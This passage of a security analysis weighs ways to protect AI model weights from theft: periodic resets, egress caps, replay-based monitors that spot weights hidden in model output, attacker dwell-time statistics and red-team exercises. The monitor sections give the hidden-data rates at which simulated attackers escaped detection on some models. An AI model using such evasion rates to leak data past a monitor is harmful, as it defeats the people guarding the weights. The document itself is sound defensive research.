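| 0.1 | 59 | 35 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 96 | 92 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 127 | 161 | 63% |

A developer with a slow response team should therefore favour resets unless thieves can easily get around them. If resets stop half of thefts and the stop probability is 0.5, resets or detectors alone gain a little over $90 million a year. Buying both gains only about $106 million, because the resets leave fewer thefts for the detectors to prevent.

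Rebuilding all the machines that hold the weights is a more expensive kind of reset, costing $250 million in the previous section's example. Doing this every 20 days would cost about $4.6 billion a year, far more than the loss it could prevent. The developer should rebuild only when it has a reason to, so a detector that can reveal one is more valuable.

A compromise is to check for an intruder first and reset only if the check finds one. Laszka and colleagues describe Pham and Cid's version of the game, in which players can test whether they have control before they move. If a check costs $2 million, checking every 20 days costs about $37 million a year, compared with $183 million for resetting that often. But if resets remove every intruder, checking is the better choice only if it catches at least 73% of them, before counting the cost of the resets it triggers.

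Resets can also make detection worse. In another paper, Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013) noted that reinstalling a server may destroy the knowledge of when an intruder compromised it. The developer could save a copy of each machine before rebuilding it, so investigators can still search for a theft that happened before the reset.

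## Controlled experiments: spotting weights hidden in model output

Resets protect best when copying is slow, and the simplest way to slow it is an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the model. If those machines can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, a full copy of a 1-terabyte model takes 1,000 days, whatever the intruder controls inside. Redwood Research's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that such a limit could make weights much easier to protect than emails or source code, because the weight files are so large.

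A model server has to send answers to customers, which limits how tightly its output can be capped. The post cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more can carry about 17 bits (zeros or ones). An intruder who replaced every answer with pieces of the weights could therefore move a terabyte in under four days, and a cap low enough to prevent that would shut down the service.

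The post suggested shrinking the answers by putting a weaker model, one the developer could tolerate losing, outside the protected machines. The protected model then sends only what the weaker one couldn't have predicted. At 0.1 bits per token, a future model of 100 terabytes could write a short book for everyone on Earth while sending out only a tenth as much data as its weights contain. A small experiment for the post got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. The author gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out every theft short of a physical one, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

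In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced responses to about 3% of their original size by asking a model for a shorter rewrite and then compressing it. If the developer lowered its cap on outgoing data by the same factor, a thief who could use the whole cap would need about 33 times as long to steal the weights. In a more extreme version, a small model outside asks the large one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits leave. This corrected 23–72% of the small model's mistakes on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones, counting only problems that a larger model could solve. But the small model did nearly as well on most benchmarks when it answered its own questions, and better on two, so much of the gain didn't come from the large model.

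### Replaying an answer

The developer has to let some answers leave its servers, but it can also check that they contain no hidden data. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Anyone with the model, the request and the seed can run the request again and should get the same answer.

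The developer can log every request, answer and seed, and have a second, trusted server replay a random sample. If an intruder has changed some tokens to carry pieces of the weights, the replay will differ from what the customer received. Replaying takes less compute than answering, because the second server already has the full text and can check all its tokens in one pass.

Replaying an honest response can also produce different tokens. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different totals, which can change the choice when two tokens are almost tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest responses from four models and found mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens. Between 41% and 87% of responses contained at least one mismatch, so a rule that treated every mismatch as theft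 would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

A better rule is based on how large a numerical error would be needed to explain the mismatch. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed this kind of comparison in *DiFR* to check that a provider is running a model as specified, so it can be useful even to a developer that never faces an attempted theft.

### An upper bound on the leak

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues credit Roy Rinberg and four co-authors with showing in November 2025 how replay can limit theft. Rinberg's team described the problem as a game in which an intruder has full control of the model server and an accomplice outside can send the server any request. The intruder gets a random string of bits, which stands in for the weights, and must pass it to the accomplice inside ordinary responses. A checker called the *warden* examines the responses. The intruder wins only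 if the warden raises no flag and the accomplice recovers every bit.

The rules allow for a strong intruder, whose accomplice may know the seed, but they also help the defender. They assume that the warden is honest, the logs are complete, and the intruder can't predict which responses the warden will check. They also assume that nothing leaves by any other route, such as the timing of messages. A developer can't rely on the results if an intruder has reached the checking server or the logs.

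The bound itself is simple. The intruder can choose only among tokens that the warden would accept. If the warden accepts k tokens at some position, the choice there carries at most

log₂ k bits

A token can carry zero bits of hidden data if only one token is acceptable at that position, 1 bit if two are, and 3 bits if eight are. If 98% of positions allow one token and 2% allow two, the average is 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 if any token is allowed.

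The team tested this on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On the largest model, the warden kept the possible leak below 0.5% of what the channel could carry, or about 0.085 bits per token. This would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200, so one that would have taken two days would take more than a year.

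This comparison overstates the benefit of replay, because the two-day thief would be sending gibberish, which a much cruder filter would notice. If a thief who had to write readable text could hide 2 bits per token (an assumed figure), replay would slow that thief by a factor of about 24. However, 0.085 bits per token is a ceiling, and a real attacker would probably achieve less. The test prompts came from ordinary users, so nobody knows how much the ceiling would rise if the accomplice sent requests chosen to produce many near-ties.

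In its summary, the team reports a false-alarm rate below 0.01% on the largest model, but in its discussion of the results it calls the rate only "minimal". Both descriptions are per token and count only tokens that the warden classed as "dangerous", its worst category. The headline results allowed up to another 0.5% of tokens to be classed as "suspicious". At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a service that checked 130 billion tokens a day would have 13 million flagged tokens to investigate, and about 5% of honest 500-token responses would contain a false alarm if errors were independent.

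### Adding up weak evidence

The faster someone steals weights through model output, the easier the theft is to detect. Answers filled with raw data are easy to spot. Hiding a tenth of a bit per token in plausible text leaves little evidence in any one response, but the evidence may accumulate. At a few hundredths of a bit per token, the changes can look almost exactly like rounding errors. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor for the two slower methods. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both their paper and the 2025 one, so the later paper is a continuation of the earlier one rather than an independent check.

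The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose that at most 10% of honest responses contain a certain kind of mismatch. The monitor could multiply the score by 5.5 after each response that contains one and by 0.5 after each response that doesn't. On honest traffic the average factor is then at most

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. Four such responses in a row would take it from 1 to 915. The alarm sounds at 200, and a theorem called Ville's inequality puts the chance that honest traffic *ever* reaches that score at no more than 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. (The real monitor averages seven scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and adjusts the factors as it goes.)

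Adding 0.5% for the risk that the trusted sample gave a misleading honest rate brings the total false-alarm risk to 1%. This is much stricter than the 1% per day in the earlier example, because it covers the whole time the monitor runs. Even with a sensitivity of only 0.5, an alarm would raise the invented developer's probability of theft from 0.3 to about 0.96.

The researchers simulated two attackers. The weaker one doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which of its changes will stand out in a replay. The stronger one knows the seed and makes changes only where a mismatch could plausibly occur without tampering. For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses from a pool of 250 recorded ones. The table gives the stronger attacker's fastest setting.

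| Model | Weaker attacker, bits per token | Median responses before the alarm | Stronger attacker, bits per token | Streams caught within 250 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every stream and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. Against the stronger attacker, the results depended on the model. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every stream even at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses, but only 5.6% of streams at 0.010. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught no streams at any of the three rates tested. The two models it did worst on also produced the most mismatches on honest traffic, which gave the attacker more places to hide data. Both models send each token through only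 part of the network, but four models are too few to show that this design is the reason.

The 2025 detector did badly in the same tests. It raised an alarm on at least 98% of honest streams for every model and on none of the weaker attacker's streams. Its strongest warning is for a kind of mismatch that occasionally occurs in honest traffic but did not occur in this attacker's streams. The test was somewhat unfair, because the 2025 paper did not specify how to combine warnings, and the later researchers chose to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token.

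Some of the newer monitor's misses may be easy to fix. It estimated its honest rates from only 125 responses per model, so it had to allow a wide margin for chance. If 10 of those 125 responses contained a given mismatch, the true rate would probably be near 8%, but the monitor would have to allow for about 19%. A thief who raised the rate to 15% would almost certainly never trigger it. If 1,000 of 12,500 responses contained the mismatch, the monitor would have to allow for only about 9%, and the same thief would probably trigger it within several hundred responses.

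The developer has to calibrate the monitor on a server known to be clean. If the weights are already leaking during calibration, the leak becomes part of the monitor's baseline, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. That requirement is awkward for a developer worried about an intruder it has never noticed. The developer also has to repeat the calibration when its software or its customers' requests change, or the 1% guarantee no longer holds. The tests handled one request at a time, while a commercial server processes many together, which often causes rounding differences.

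### How long an unseen theft takes

At 0.03 bits per token, roughly the rate that went unnoticed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 1-terabyte file needs

8 trillion bits / 0.03 = 267 trillion tokens

The time this takes depends on how many tokens a day carry hidden data. In the next table, the first row uses 1% of Altman's figure, the second uses the full figure, and the last two are assumptions about busier services.

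| Tokens a day carrying hidden data | No checks (17 bits per token) | At the 2025 ceiling (0.085 bits) | At the undetected rate (0.03 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 year | 198 years | 562 years |
| 130 billion | 3.6 days | 2 years | 5.6 years |
| 1 trillion | 11 hours | 94 days | 267 days |
| 10 trillion | 1 hour | 9 days | 27 days |

A thief is unlikely to control anything close to all the traffic. Creating that many fake requests would be conspicuous, as Redwood Research noted, and altering real customers' answers risks complaints about quality. But the last row shows that on a very busy service, a thief could finish within a month even at a rate the monitor missed. The thief might also compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this could cut a theft from months to days.

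These times are a long extrapolation from the experiment. A stream of 250 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 70,000 tokens, which at 0.03 bits each carry about 260 bytes. Nobody has tested whether the same attacker would stay hidden for billions of times as long. More responses won't reveal an attacker whose mismatches stay within the monitor's allowance, but they will eventually reveal one whose mismatches exceed it even slightly.

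A secret as small as a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens at this rate, or some 30 responses. A thief who has already stolen an encrypted backup of the weights by another route needs only the key to read it, so the developer should keep the keys to its backups off the servers that answer customers.

### Detection that also prevents

Replay catches an attacker who copies the weights quickly. Copying slowly enough to stay hidden may take so long that the model is out of date before the copy is complete. The detector can therefore protect the weights without ever raising an alarm, which makes it hard to assign to either the detection or the prevention budget. A developer that judged it by the number of thieves it caught would undervalue it.

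Delay also gives everything else more time to work. Brown and colleagues modelled the chance that a thief finishes unseen as

(1 − p)^T

where p is the chance of discovery each day and T the number of days the copying takes. If p is 1%, a 20-day theft succeeds 82% of the time and a 267-day theft only 7% of the time.

The formula treats p as fixed, but a slower theft is usually harder to detect. If copying ten times as slowly also cuts p from 1% to 0.1%, a 200-day theft still succeeds 82% of the time, and the delay gains the developer nothing. Delay does help when the theft could be exposed or stopped by something that doesn't depend on how fast the data flows, such as a routine server replacement, a software update that closes the way in, or a tip from a defector.

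Scheduled resets are another example. If the developer resets every 20 days, a thief who needs 267 days has to get back in at least 13 times. With an 80% chance of success each time, the chance of managing all 13 is about 5%. Redwood Research also proposed making partial copies harder to combine by regularly shuffling the numbers in the weights without affecting the model's answers. Pieces copied before and after a shuffle wouldn't match until the thief worked out how to realign them. Brown and colleagues studied this defence and two others, and preferred a forensic watermark in the weights, which helps to trace a stolen copy but doesn't slow the theft.

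For the invented developer, slower copying raises the chance of stopping the theft, as in the earlier example of a 32-day copy. If copying takes 35 days or more, every alarm in that example comes in time. Spending plus remaining loss then falls to about $732 million a year, from $946 million with a 20-day copy. The delay is therefore worth up to $214 million a year, and possibly less because slower copying may also delay the alarms.

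The checking itself looks cheap by comparison. The 2025 team estimated that one processor replaying responses could check the output of about 200,000 processors serving customers, because a small random sample is enough. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, for example, a sample of 459 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The check must still recognise that response as altered, which is hard with the stronger attacker. Against the weaker attacker, infrequent checks would be enough. If the developer replayed one response in 10,000 and needed 14 replays to raise the alarm, the thief would have sent out about 0.6 megabytes before the alarm. A thief who altered only some of the responses would go undetected for longer but would also copy the weights more slowly.

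All of this applies to a single outgoing connection. A thief with several available will use the fastest, so the $214 million falls to zero if any other connection still allows a copy in 20 days. To make 267 days the shortest possible time for a 1-terabyte model, the developer would have to limit all its other outgoing connections to a combined 3.7 gigabytes a day. It should therefore cap those connections before paying for replay. Before doing either, it should remove stray copies of the weights, because neither measure protects a copy on a researcher's laptop.

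## Field statistics: what attacker dwell times reveal

Those experiments used simulated thieves. Figures on real intruders come mostly from incident-response firms, which companies hire to investigate break-ins. The headline figure is often the median dwell time, the time between a break-in and its detection. In one well-known series, it has fallen from more than a year to two weeks. The median can stay low even if most spies are never caught, so this drop doesn't show that a developer can rely on detection.

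Investigators compute the median dwell time by counting the days in each case from the first evidence of the intruder to the day someone noticed, then sorting the cases by length and taking the middle one. The median doesn't show how long the longest stays were. If one of the longest had lasted 2,000 days instead of 200, the median would be the same.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, has dwell-time figures going back to 2011. Its *M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. It covers only targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated.

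| Year | Median dwell time, all cases (days) | Cases the victim discovered (days) | Cases the victim learned of from someone else (days) | Share the victim discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

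In 2025, police, security companies and other outsiders alerted the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in 14%, typically with a ransom note. The median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get jobs and earn money for the regime.

Some of the long-term fall in dwell time is probably real. In 2018, 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated had lasted more than six months, compared with about 12% in 2025. But victims haven't become steadily better at noticing intruders themselves. Their share of discoveries has moved between 31% and 62% since 2012, with no clear trend. It was about the same in 2025 as in 2016, when the median dwell time was 99 days.

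### Other firms, other customers

*Nowhere, man* (2026), from the security company Sophos, reports a median dwell time of only three days, based on 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025. Sophos' customers are much smaller than a frontier AI developer. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84% of the cases, and more than half of the organisations that needed help had 250 employees or fewer.

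About two-thirds of the cases came from customers whose networks Sophos already monitored, and their median dwell time was two days. For companies that called in Sophos's incident-response teams, the median was five days, or six in cases without ransomware. Monitoring probably shortens dwell times, but the two groups aren't directly comparable. A monitored customer often becomes a case because an alarm went off, so intrusions that set off no alarm are missing from that group.

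Changes in what a firm sells can also change its statistics. The previous edition of Sophos (2025) drew on just over 400 cases. In the new edition, attempts to misuse business email accounts rose fourfold. Sophos suspects this is because it began offering investigations by the hour, which made small ones affordable.

Unit 42 (2026), the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, works with large organisations, so its clients are more like an AI developer. It responded to more than 750 major incidents in 2025, each serious enough that the client's own security team asked for help. Such data leave out intrusions that the client's team handled alone or never noticed.

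Sophos may be right that prevention still beats detection in both outcomes and effort, but incident-response cases can't establish this, because these cases come from attacks that prevention didn't stop. Unit 42's finding that preventable gaps contributed to over 90% of breaches doesn't settle the question either, because those gaps include "limited visibility," which is addressed by detection.

Attackers can steal data even when their dwell time is short. In Sophos's cases, they took the data about 79 hours after the attack began and a little under two hours before anyone detected them. Detection within three or four days is fast compared with Mandiant's figures, but it was still too late to stop the theft of a small file.

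### BRICKSTORM

The espionage campaign using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives intruders lasting remote access, best illustrates the problem for model weights. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins at American law firms, technology companies and other organisations that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025. It attributes the campaign to groups with suspected links to China. The intruders had gone undetected for an average of 393 days.

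The attackers hid on network appliances, such as the devices that let staff connect from home. These appliances can't run *endpoint detection and response* (EDR), the software many companies use to watch laptops and servers for suspicious behaviour. Companies also often leave the appliances out of their equipment lists and central log collection.

The intruders used an appliance and valid passwords to log in to vCenter, the software that manages a company's virtual machines. In at least two cases they cloned important servers, such as the domain controller, which holds the passwords for a Windows network. They never switched the clones on, so the security software inside never ran, but they could still open the disks and copy the files. In one set of logs, the clone was gone 28 minutes after the copying began.

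In several cases, the intruders also used legitimate passwords to log in to internal code stores and download whole repositories of source code. At one company, after the investigation had begun, they installed a new copy of the backdoor with a timer that kept it silent until a date months later.

Investigators often couldn't tell how the intruders got in because the logs from that time no longer existed. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, according to Mandiant. Some keep them for 360 days, but those logs would still miss the first 33 days of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, which is long enough for a 20-day copy. In several cases the intruders had removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups.

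Restoring a virtual machine from a clean copy, one of the cheaper kinds of resecuring, wouldn't remove an intruder from the vCenter server that manages the machine. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, wrote in the summary *M-Trends 2026* that BRICKSTORM and similar malware routinely survive reboots and standard clean-ups.

The 393-day average covers only the intrusions that someone had found by then. The Stack reported that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expected many organisations that searched for these intruders to discover that the intruders had been inside for some time. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* says that companies could keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years. The average for the whole campaign could therefore be longer.

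### How the median hides undetected spies

In a hypothetical year with 100 intrusions, 60 are ransomware attacks that the criminals announce after 5 days. The other 40 are espionage. Victims find 20 of these after 122 days and never find the other 20. The counts are invented, but the two durations are Mandiant's medians for ransomware attacks that the attacker announced and for espionage.

A report on that year can include only the 80 intrusions that were discovered. The 60 shortest each lasted 5 days, so the median dwell time is 5 days. The report would be the same if spies had carried out another 180 intrusions that nobody found.

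| | 20 intrusions never found | 200 intrusions never found |
|---|---|---|
| Reported median dwell time | 5 days | 5 days |
| Share of all intrusions found | 80% | 29% |
| Share of espionage found | 50% | 9% |

Ransomware keeps the median dwell time in these statistics low. A short dwell time in a ransomware case can reflect when the attacker chose to act, even if the victim has no detectors.

But the example exaggerates the effect of ransomware on Mandiant's figures, since ransomware made up only 13% of its investigations in 2025. Of the remaining cases, 59% were discovered within 30 days, so the median would be under a month even without ransomware. The omission of undiscovered intrusions is a more serious problem, because sorting the cases differently cannot correct for it.

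Better detection can even raise the median dwell time. If a new search method uncovered 50 of the 200 hidden intrusions in the example, each after 400 days, the reported median would rise from 5 days to 122. Someone who saw only the median would think that defenders had become much worse at detection, even though they had improved.

Something similar may have happened in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time from 11 days to 14 largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives, notes that espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered, up from 8%. Both increases could mean that there was more espionage, that victims found more of it, or that more of the victims hired Mandiant.

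### What survival analysis could recover

*Survival analysis*, a set of statistical methods for incomplete records of how long something lasts, can handle some of the gaps in dwell-time data. The name reflects that researchers often use these methods to study how long patients live after treatment.

A dwell time is *censored* when investigators know about an intrusion but can't measure its full length. For example, if the intruder already appears in the oldest surviving log, which is 90 days old, the stay lasted at least 90 days. Suppose one intruder stayed 10 days, another 40, and three others at least 90. Recording the last three stays as 90 days gives an average of 64, which is too low unless all three intruders arrived exactly when the logs began. Survival analysis treats those stays as "90 or more", which gives a median of at least 90 days.

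*Truncation* is harder to correct because undetected intrusions are missing from the data, whereas a medical study has records of the patients who are alive when it ends. Recent intrusions are especially likely to be missing, because the ones that take years to find haven't been found yet.

When the number of attacks is growing, discovery looks faster than it is. The next table shows an invented example in which attacks double every year and victims always take the same amount of time to find them.

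| Year of break-in | Found in the same year | Found a year later | Found two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 2024 | 20 | 40 | not yet known |
| 2025 | 40 | not yet known | not yet known |

A firm's report for 2025 would cover the 110 intrusions that victims found that year, of which 40 began in 2025, 40 in 2024 and 30 in 2023. It would show that victims found 36% of them in the year they began. But of the 60 known intrusions that began in 2023, victims found only 10, or 17%, in 2023. Survival analysis can correct for this by comparing intrusions that began at the same time, as long as the speed of discovery hasn't changed.

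An analyst would need the start date of each intrusion to make this correction. M-Trends gives only medians and broad ranges, while Sophos publishes its underlying data. But no correction can show how many intrusions from 2023 are still hidden. The first row would be the same whether 5 or 5,000 remained hidden, so estimating that number requires other evidence, such as tests with staged intrusions.

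### More informative figures

The 122-day median for espionage is more useful to a developer than the global median because it leaves out criminals who want the victim to know about the intrusion. It still covers only spies who were caught. Those who remain hidden would probably take longer to find, so the median for all espionage is probably higher than 122 days.

In 2025, about half the victims in Mandiant's cases learned of the intrusion from someone else. Some might eventually have noticed it themselves, but an AI developer shouldn't count on a warning from outside, because a state running stolen weights in its own data centre may give outsiders nothing to report.

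The share of victims who discover an intrusion themselves can rise even if they get no better at detecting intrusions. It rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025, which Kutscher took as a sign that organisations are getting better at seeing what happens in their networks. But fewer warnings from outsiders could explain the entire increase. Of every 100 victims in 2024, 43 discovered the intrusion themselves, outsiders told 43 and attackers told 14. If outsiders had told only 26 and nothing else had changed, the share who discovered it themselves would have been 43 out of 83, or 52%.

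It also helps to report the age of the oldest evidence alongside the age of the oldest log. If a company has 360 days of logs and the first sign of the intruder is 40 days old, the intrusion is probably about 40 days old. If another company has only 90 days of logs and the intruder appears on the first day, the intrusion could be much older, so the company has no good reason to believe a dwell time based on those logs.

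### Stopping a 20-day theft

In the hypothetical example, a thief needs 20 days to copy the developer's weights. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage is 122 days, so a thief who started copying on the first day would finish 102 days before anyone noticed.

To turn this into a stop probability, suppose victims have the same chance of discovering a spy every day, with a median of 122 days, and that the response takes 5 days. The alarm must then come in the first 15 days, which happens in about 8% of the cases that are ever discovered. That is well below the 18% at which detectors became worth buying after $448 million of prevention, so they would not be worth buying at that point unless late alarms are also useful. Real dwell times are more spread out than this assumes, so the true figure could be higher.

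If the thief needs 100 days to reach the weights, an alarm at any time in the first 115 days is early enough, and the probability of stopping the theft rises a great deal, to about 48%. Separate networks and narrow permissions therefore make detection more valuable even if they only slow the intruder down. But this holds only if those barriers work, and in Sophos's cases, attackers typically tried to get into the system that controls a company's user accounts within 3.4 hours.

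Logs are useful even when an alarm comes too late to stop a theft. In the earlier example, the developer searched its records at the end of each year with a sensitivity of 0.5. If it keeps logs for only 90 days, it can find traces only of copying that began in roughly the last 110 days of the year. That covers 30% of thefts if they are equally likely at any time, so the sensitivity falls to about 0.15. A search that finds nothing then lowers the probability of theft from 0.30 to only 0.27, instead of 0.18. For the decision about the $1 billion precaution, the search was worth $100 million, but with 90-day logs it is worth nothing.

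Searching every 90 days would also close this gap, but only for signs the developer already knows to look for. By the time Mandiant released a scanner for BRICKSTORM in September 2025, the average intruder it had found had been inside for more than a year. A developer that keeps old logs and backups can search them when it learns about a new kind of attack. These records can also help show what an intruder took, and according to Mandiant's executive edition, a company that can't show this may have to assume and disclose the worst.

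Keeping all records would be expensive. EDR products usually retain their detailed records for only 7 to 30 days, and Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for only a week or a day by default. Mandiant recommends copying the most useful records, such as those of logins and access to sensitive systems, to long-term storage.

For the developer, that list should start with every access to the weights and the amount of data each machine sends out. At 100 bytes per machine per day, ten years of daily totals for 10,000 machines would fit in under 4 gigabytes. A thief who moved 100 gigabytes a day through a network appliance would stand out in these totals, because the appliance's management connection should contact the internet only for updates and crash reports. The theft would not stand out if the thief hid the weights in ordinary customer traffic.

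The developer should send these records immediately to a separate system that the intruder can't reach, since Mandiant has investigated state-sponsored intruders who erased their traces from the logs. It should also set an alarm for any machine that stops sending records. The cause would often be a misconfiguration, but it could also be an intruder trying to hide, and the alarm could be the first sign of them.

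## Detection tests: estimating intrusions that nobody saw

A detector's sensitivity is the number of intrusions it caught divided by the number that took place, but the developer has no record of the second number. Catching eight intrusions in a year means a sensitivity of 100% if only eight took place and 8% if a hundred did. Every estimate therefore relies on a substitute that can be counted, such as staged break-ins, and its accuracy depends on how well the substitute represents real intrusions.

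### Staged break-ins

In a *red-team exercise*, a friendly team breaks into an organisation's network without warning the staff who watch it. The organisers know how many break-ins they staged, so they can count how many the staff missed.

Few organisations publish the results of these tests. CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, described a three-month exercise it ran in 2022 at a large operator of critical infrastructure. The operator was good at prevention. CISA's team found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses and couldn't crack the passwords of any of 610 service accounts, so it tricked employees by email. It then took over the server that holds the network's passwords and moved between sites, and nobody reacted. A login prompt for a second proof of identity kept the team out of one of its two target systems, and the team ran out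 of time before reaching the other.

In 2023 CISA simulated a state attacker at a large federal agency. After five months the agency's security team didn't appear to be investigating, so CISA told it about the intrusion. Some detectors had quarantined several of the intruders' tools, including the first one sent by email, but the staff didn't always review the alerts. System administrators had also spent weeks looking into strange network activity without the security team knowing. The organisation's sensitivity was therefore close to zero, even though its software had some.

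In August 2026, CISA published the results of two exercises with very different outcomes. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA's red team took over workstations at a government organisation and then read the security staff's email to see whether they had noticed. The staff had received genuine alerts, but thousands of false alarms obscured them. They examined some of the genuine alerts but couldn't work out who owned the system involved and marked the activity as a false alarm, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026). At a water organisation, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security staff isolated their machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

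Paganini attributes the difference entirely to detection and response. That is probably too strong, because the government organisation's employees received the malicious emails from a trusted internal address. The water organisation would have had a perfect score if the exercise had ended at the first step, but CISA arranged for the team to start again from a machine inside the network. From there, the team took over the whole Windows network and reached sensitive systems before the staff caught it at the gateway to the industrial equipment.

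CISA has published results from only a handful of these exercises, and most of the organisations tested had asked for them, so the average result would not be a reliable estimate for the industry.

### What a perfect record proves

Suppose the invented developer ran 30 exercises and its security team caught every one. If the team's true miss rate is m, the chance of such a record is (1 − m)³⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

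m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So 30 exercises without a miss still allow a miss rate of about 10%. With more than about ten exercises, 3 divided by the number of exercises gives nearly the same answer.

| Exercises, all caught | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The water organisation's three quick detections would belong in the second row if they were independent. But they came from one email campaign, so the first row may be more accurate. A developer with one team running three-month exercises back to back would need about 75 years to complete 299 of them.

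The calculation also assumes that the exercises are a random sample of the attacks the developer wants to know about. Thirty repetitions of one attack show only how well the team catches that attack.

### Planted test events

A cheaper approach is to stage single events instead of whole intrusions. At the end of the 2022 exercise, the CISA team deliberately set off 13 events that should have provoked a response, such as creating a new administrator account. Ten of them, including the transfer of 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside machine, drew no reaction. The other three did:

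- The staff isolated a machine that was collecting information about the network's users and computers.
- Antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file.
- Four users reported simulated ransomware.

The organisation reacted to three of the 13 events, or 23%, so the advisory's summary that it detected nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response, is too harsh. If the events were independent and representative, the 95% confidence interval would run from 5% to 54%.

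The percentage also depends on what counts as detection. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* includes a twelve-row table of similar events at another critical infrastructure organisation. Staff noticed and acted on the events in four rows. In another four, automatic systems responded, for example by removing a new account's administrator rights, but nobody investigated. The detection rate is therefore 33% or 67%, depending on whether automatic responses count. These figures are uncertain because the red team couldn't see everything the defenders did.

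One failure in that exercise was easy to fix. Somebody had switched off the alert for new administrator accounts. After the test revealed this, the organisation turned the alert back on, the team repeated the event, and the alert appeared. A developer could run tests like this every week to find sensors that have stopped working.

The same organisation probably blocked the team's first attempt to send out 1 gigabyte, but the team then succeeded by sending the data in 100-megabyte pieces. Hours later, the organisation cut off the machine and the address the team was using, but the data had already left. A thief copying a 2-terabyte weights file would have needed 20,000 such pieces, so the same response might have come before the copy was complete.

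Planted events are usually easier to catch than a real theft, because the testers want somebody to react. The developer should therefore also test whether it can detect a quiet transfer. It could store a file of random numbers as large as the weights, protect it in the same way, and have a team try to copy it out slowly.

### Coverage maps and product evaluations

Many security teams report their *coverage*, which usually means the share of attack techniques on some list that their detectors would catch. The best-known list is ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. The team marks each technique for which it has a detector, and if it marks 80 out of 100, it reports "80% coverage".

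The share of intrusions caught could be very different from the share of techniques covered. Suppose a theft requires six techniques and every detector works. An intruder who picked six of the 100 techniques at random would set off at least one alarm more than 99.9% of the time, but one who picked only from the 20 uncovered techniques would never set one off. A skilled team might well manage this. At the federal agency, CISA's team read some of the detection rules from machines it had taken over and used them to find safe places for its tools.

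The map can also mark a method as detectable when it is not. The agency had rules for detecting a method of stealing and cracking service-account passwords, but they relied on particular command and file names and missed CISA's team using the method. The other organisation's map could have included the alert that somebody had switched off.

An intrusion with many steps won't necessarily be detected. For the 2022 exercise, CISA listed ten kinds of high-risk activity that the organisation could have detected but didn't. If each had an independent 50% chance of detection, the chance of missing all ten would be about 0.1%. The misses more likely had a common cause, such as insufficient monitoring, and the developer can't find that by counting detection rules.

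MITRE also evaluates security products by imitating known attackers and recording which steps each product detects. SC Media's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations results bared* reports that the 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a hacking group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-backed operation. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, 11 vendors took part, down from 19 in 2024. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew, citing the resources required.

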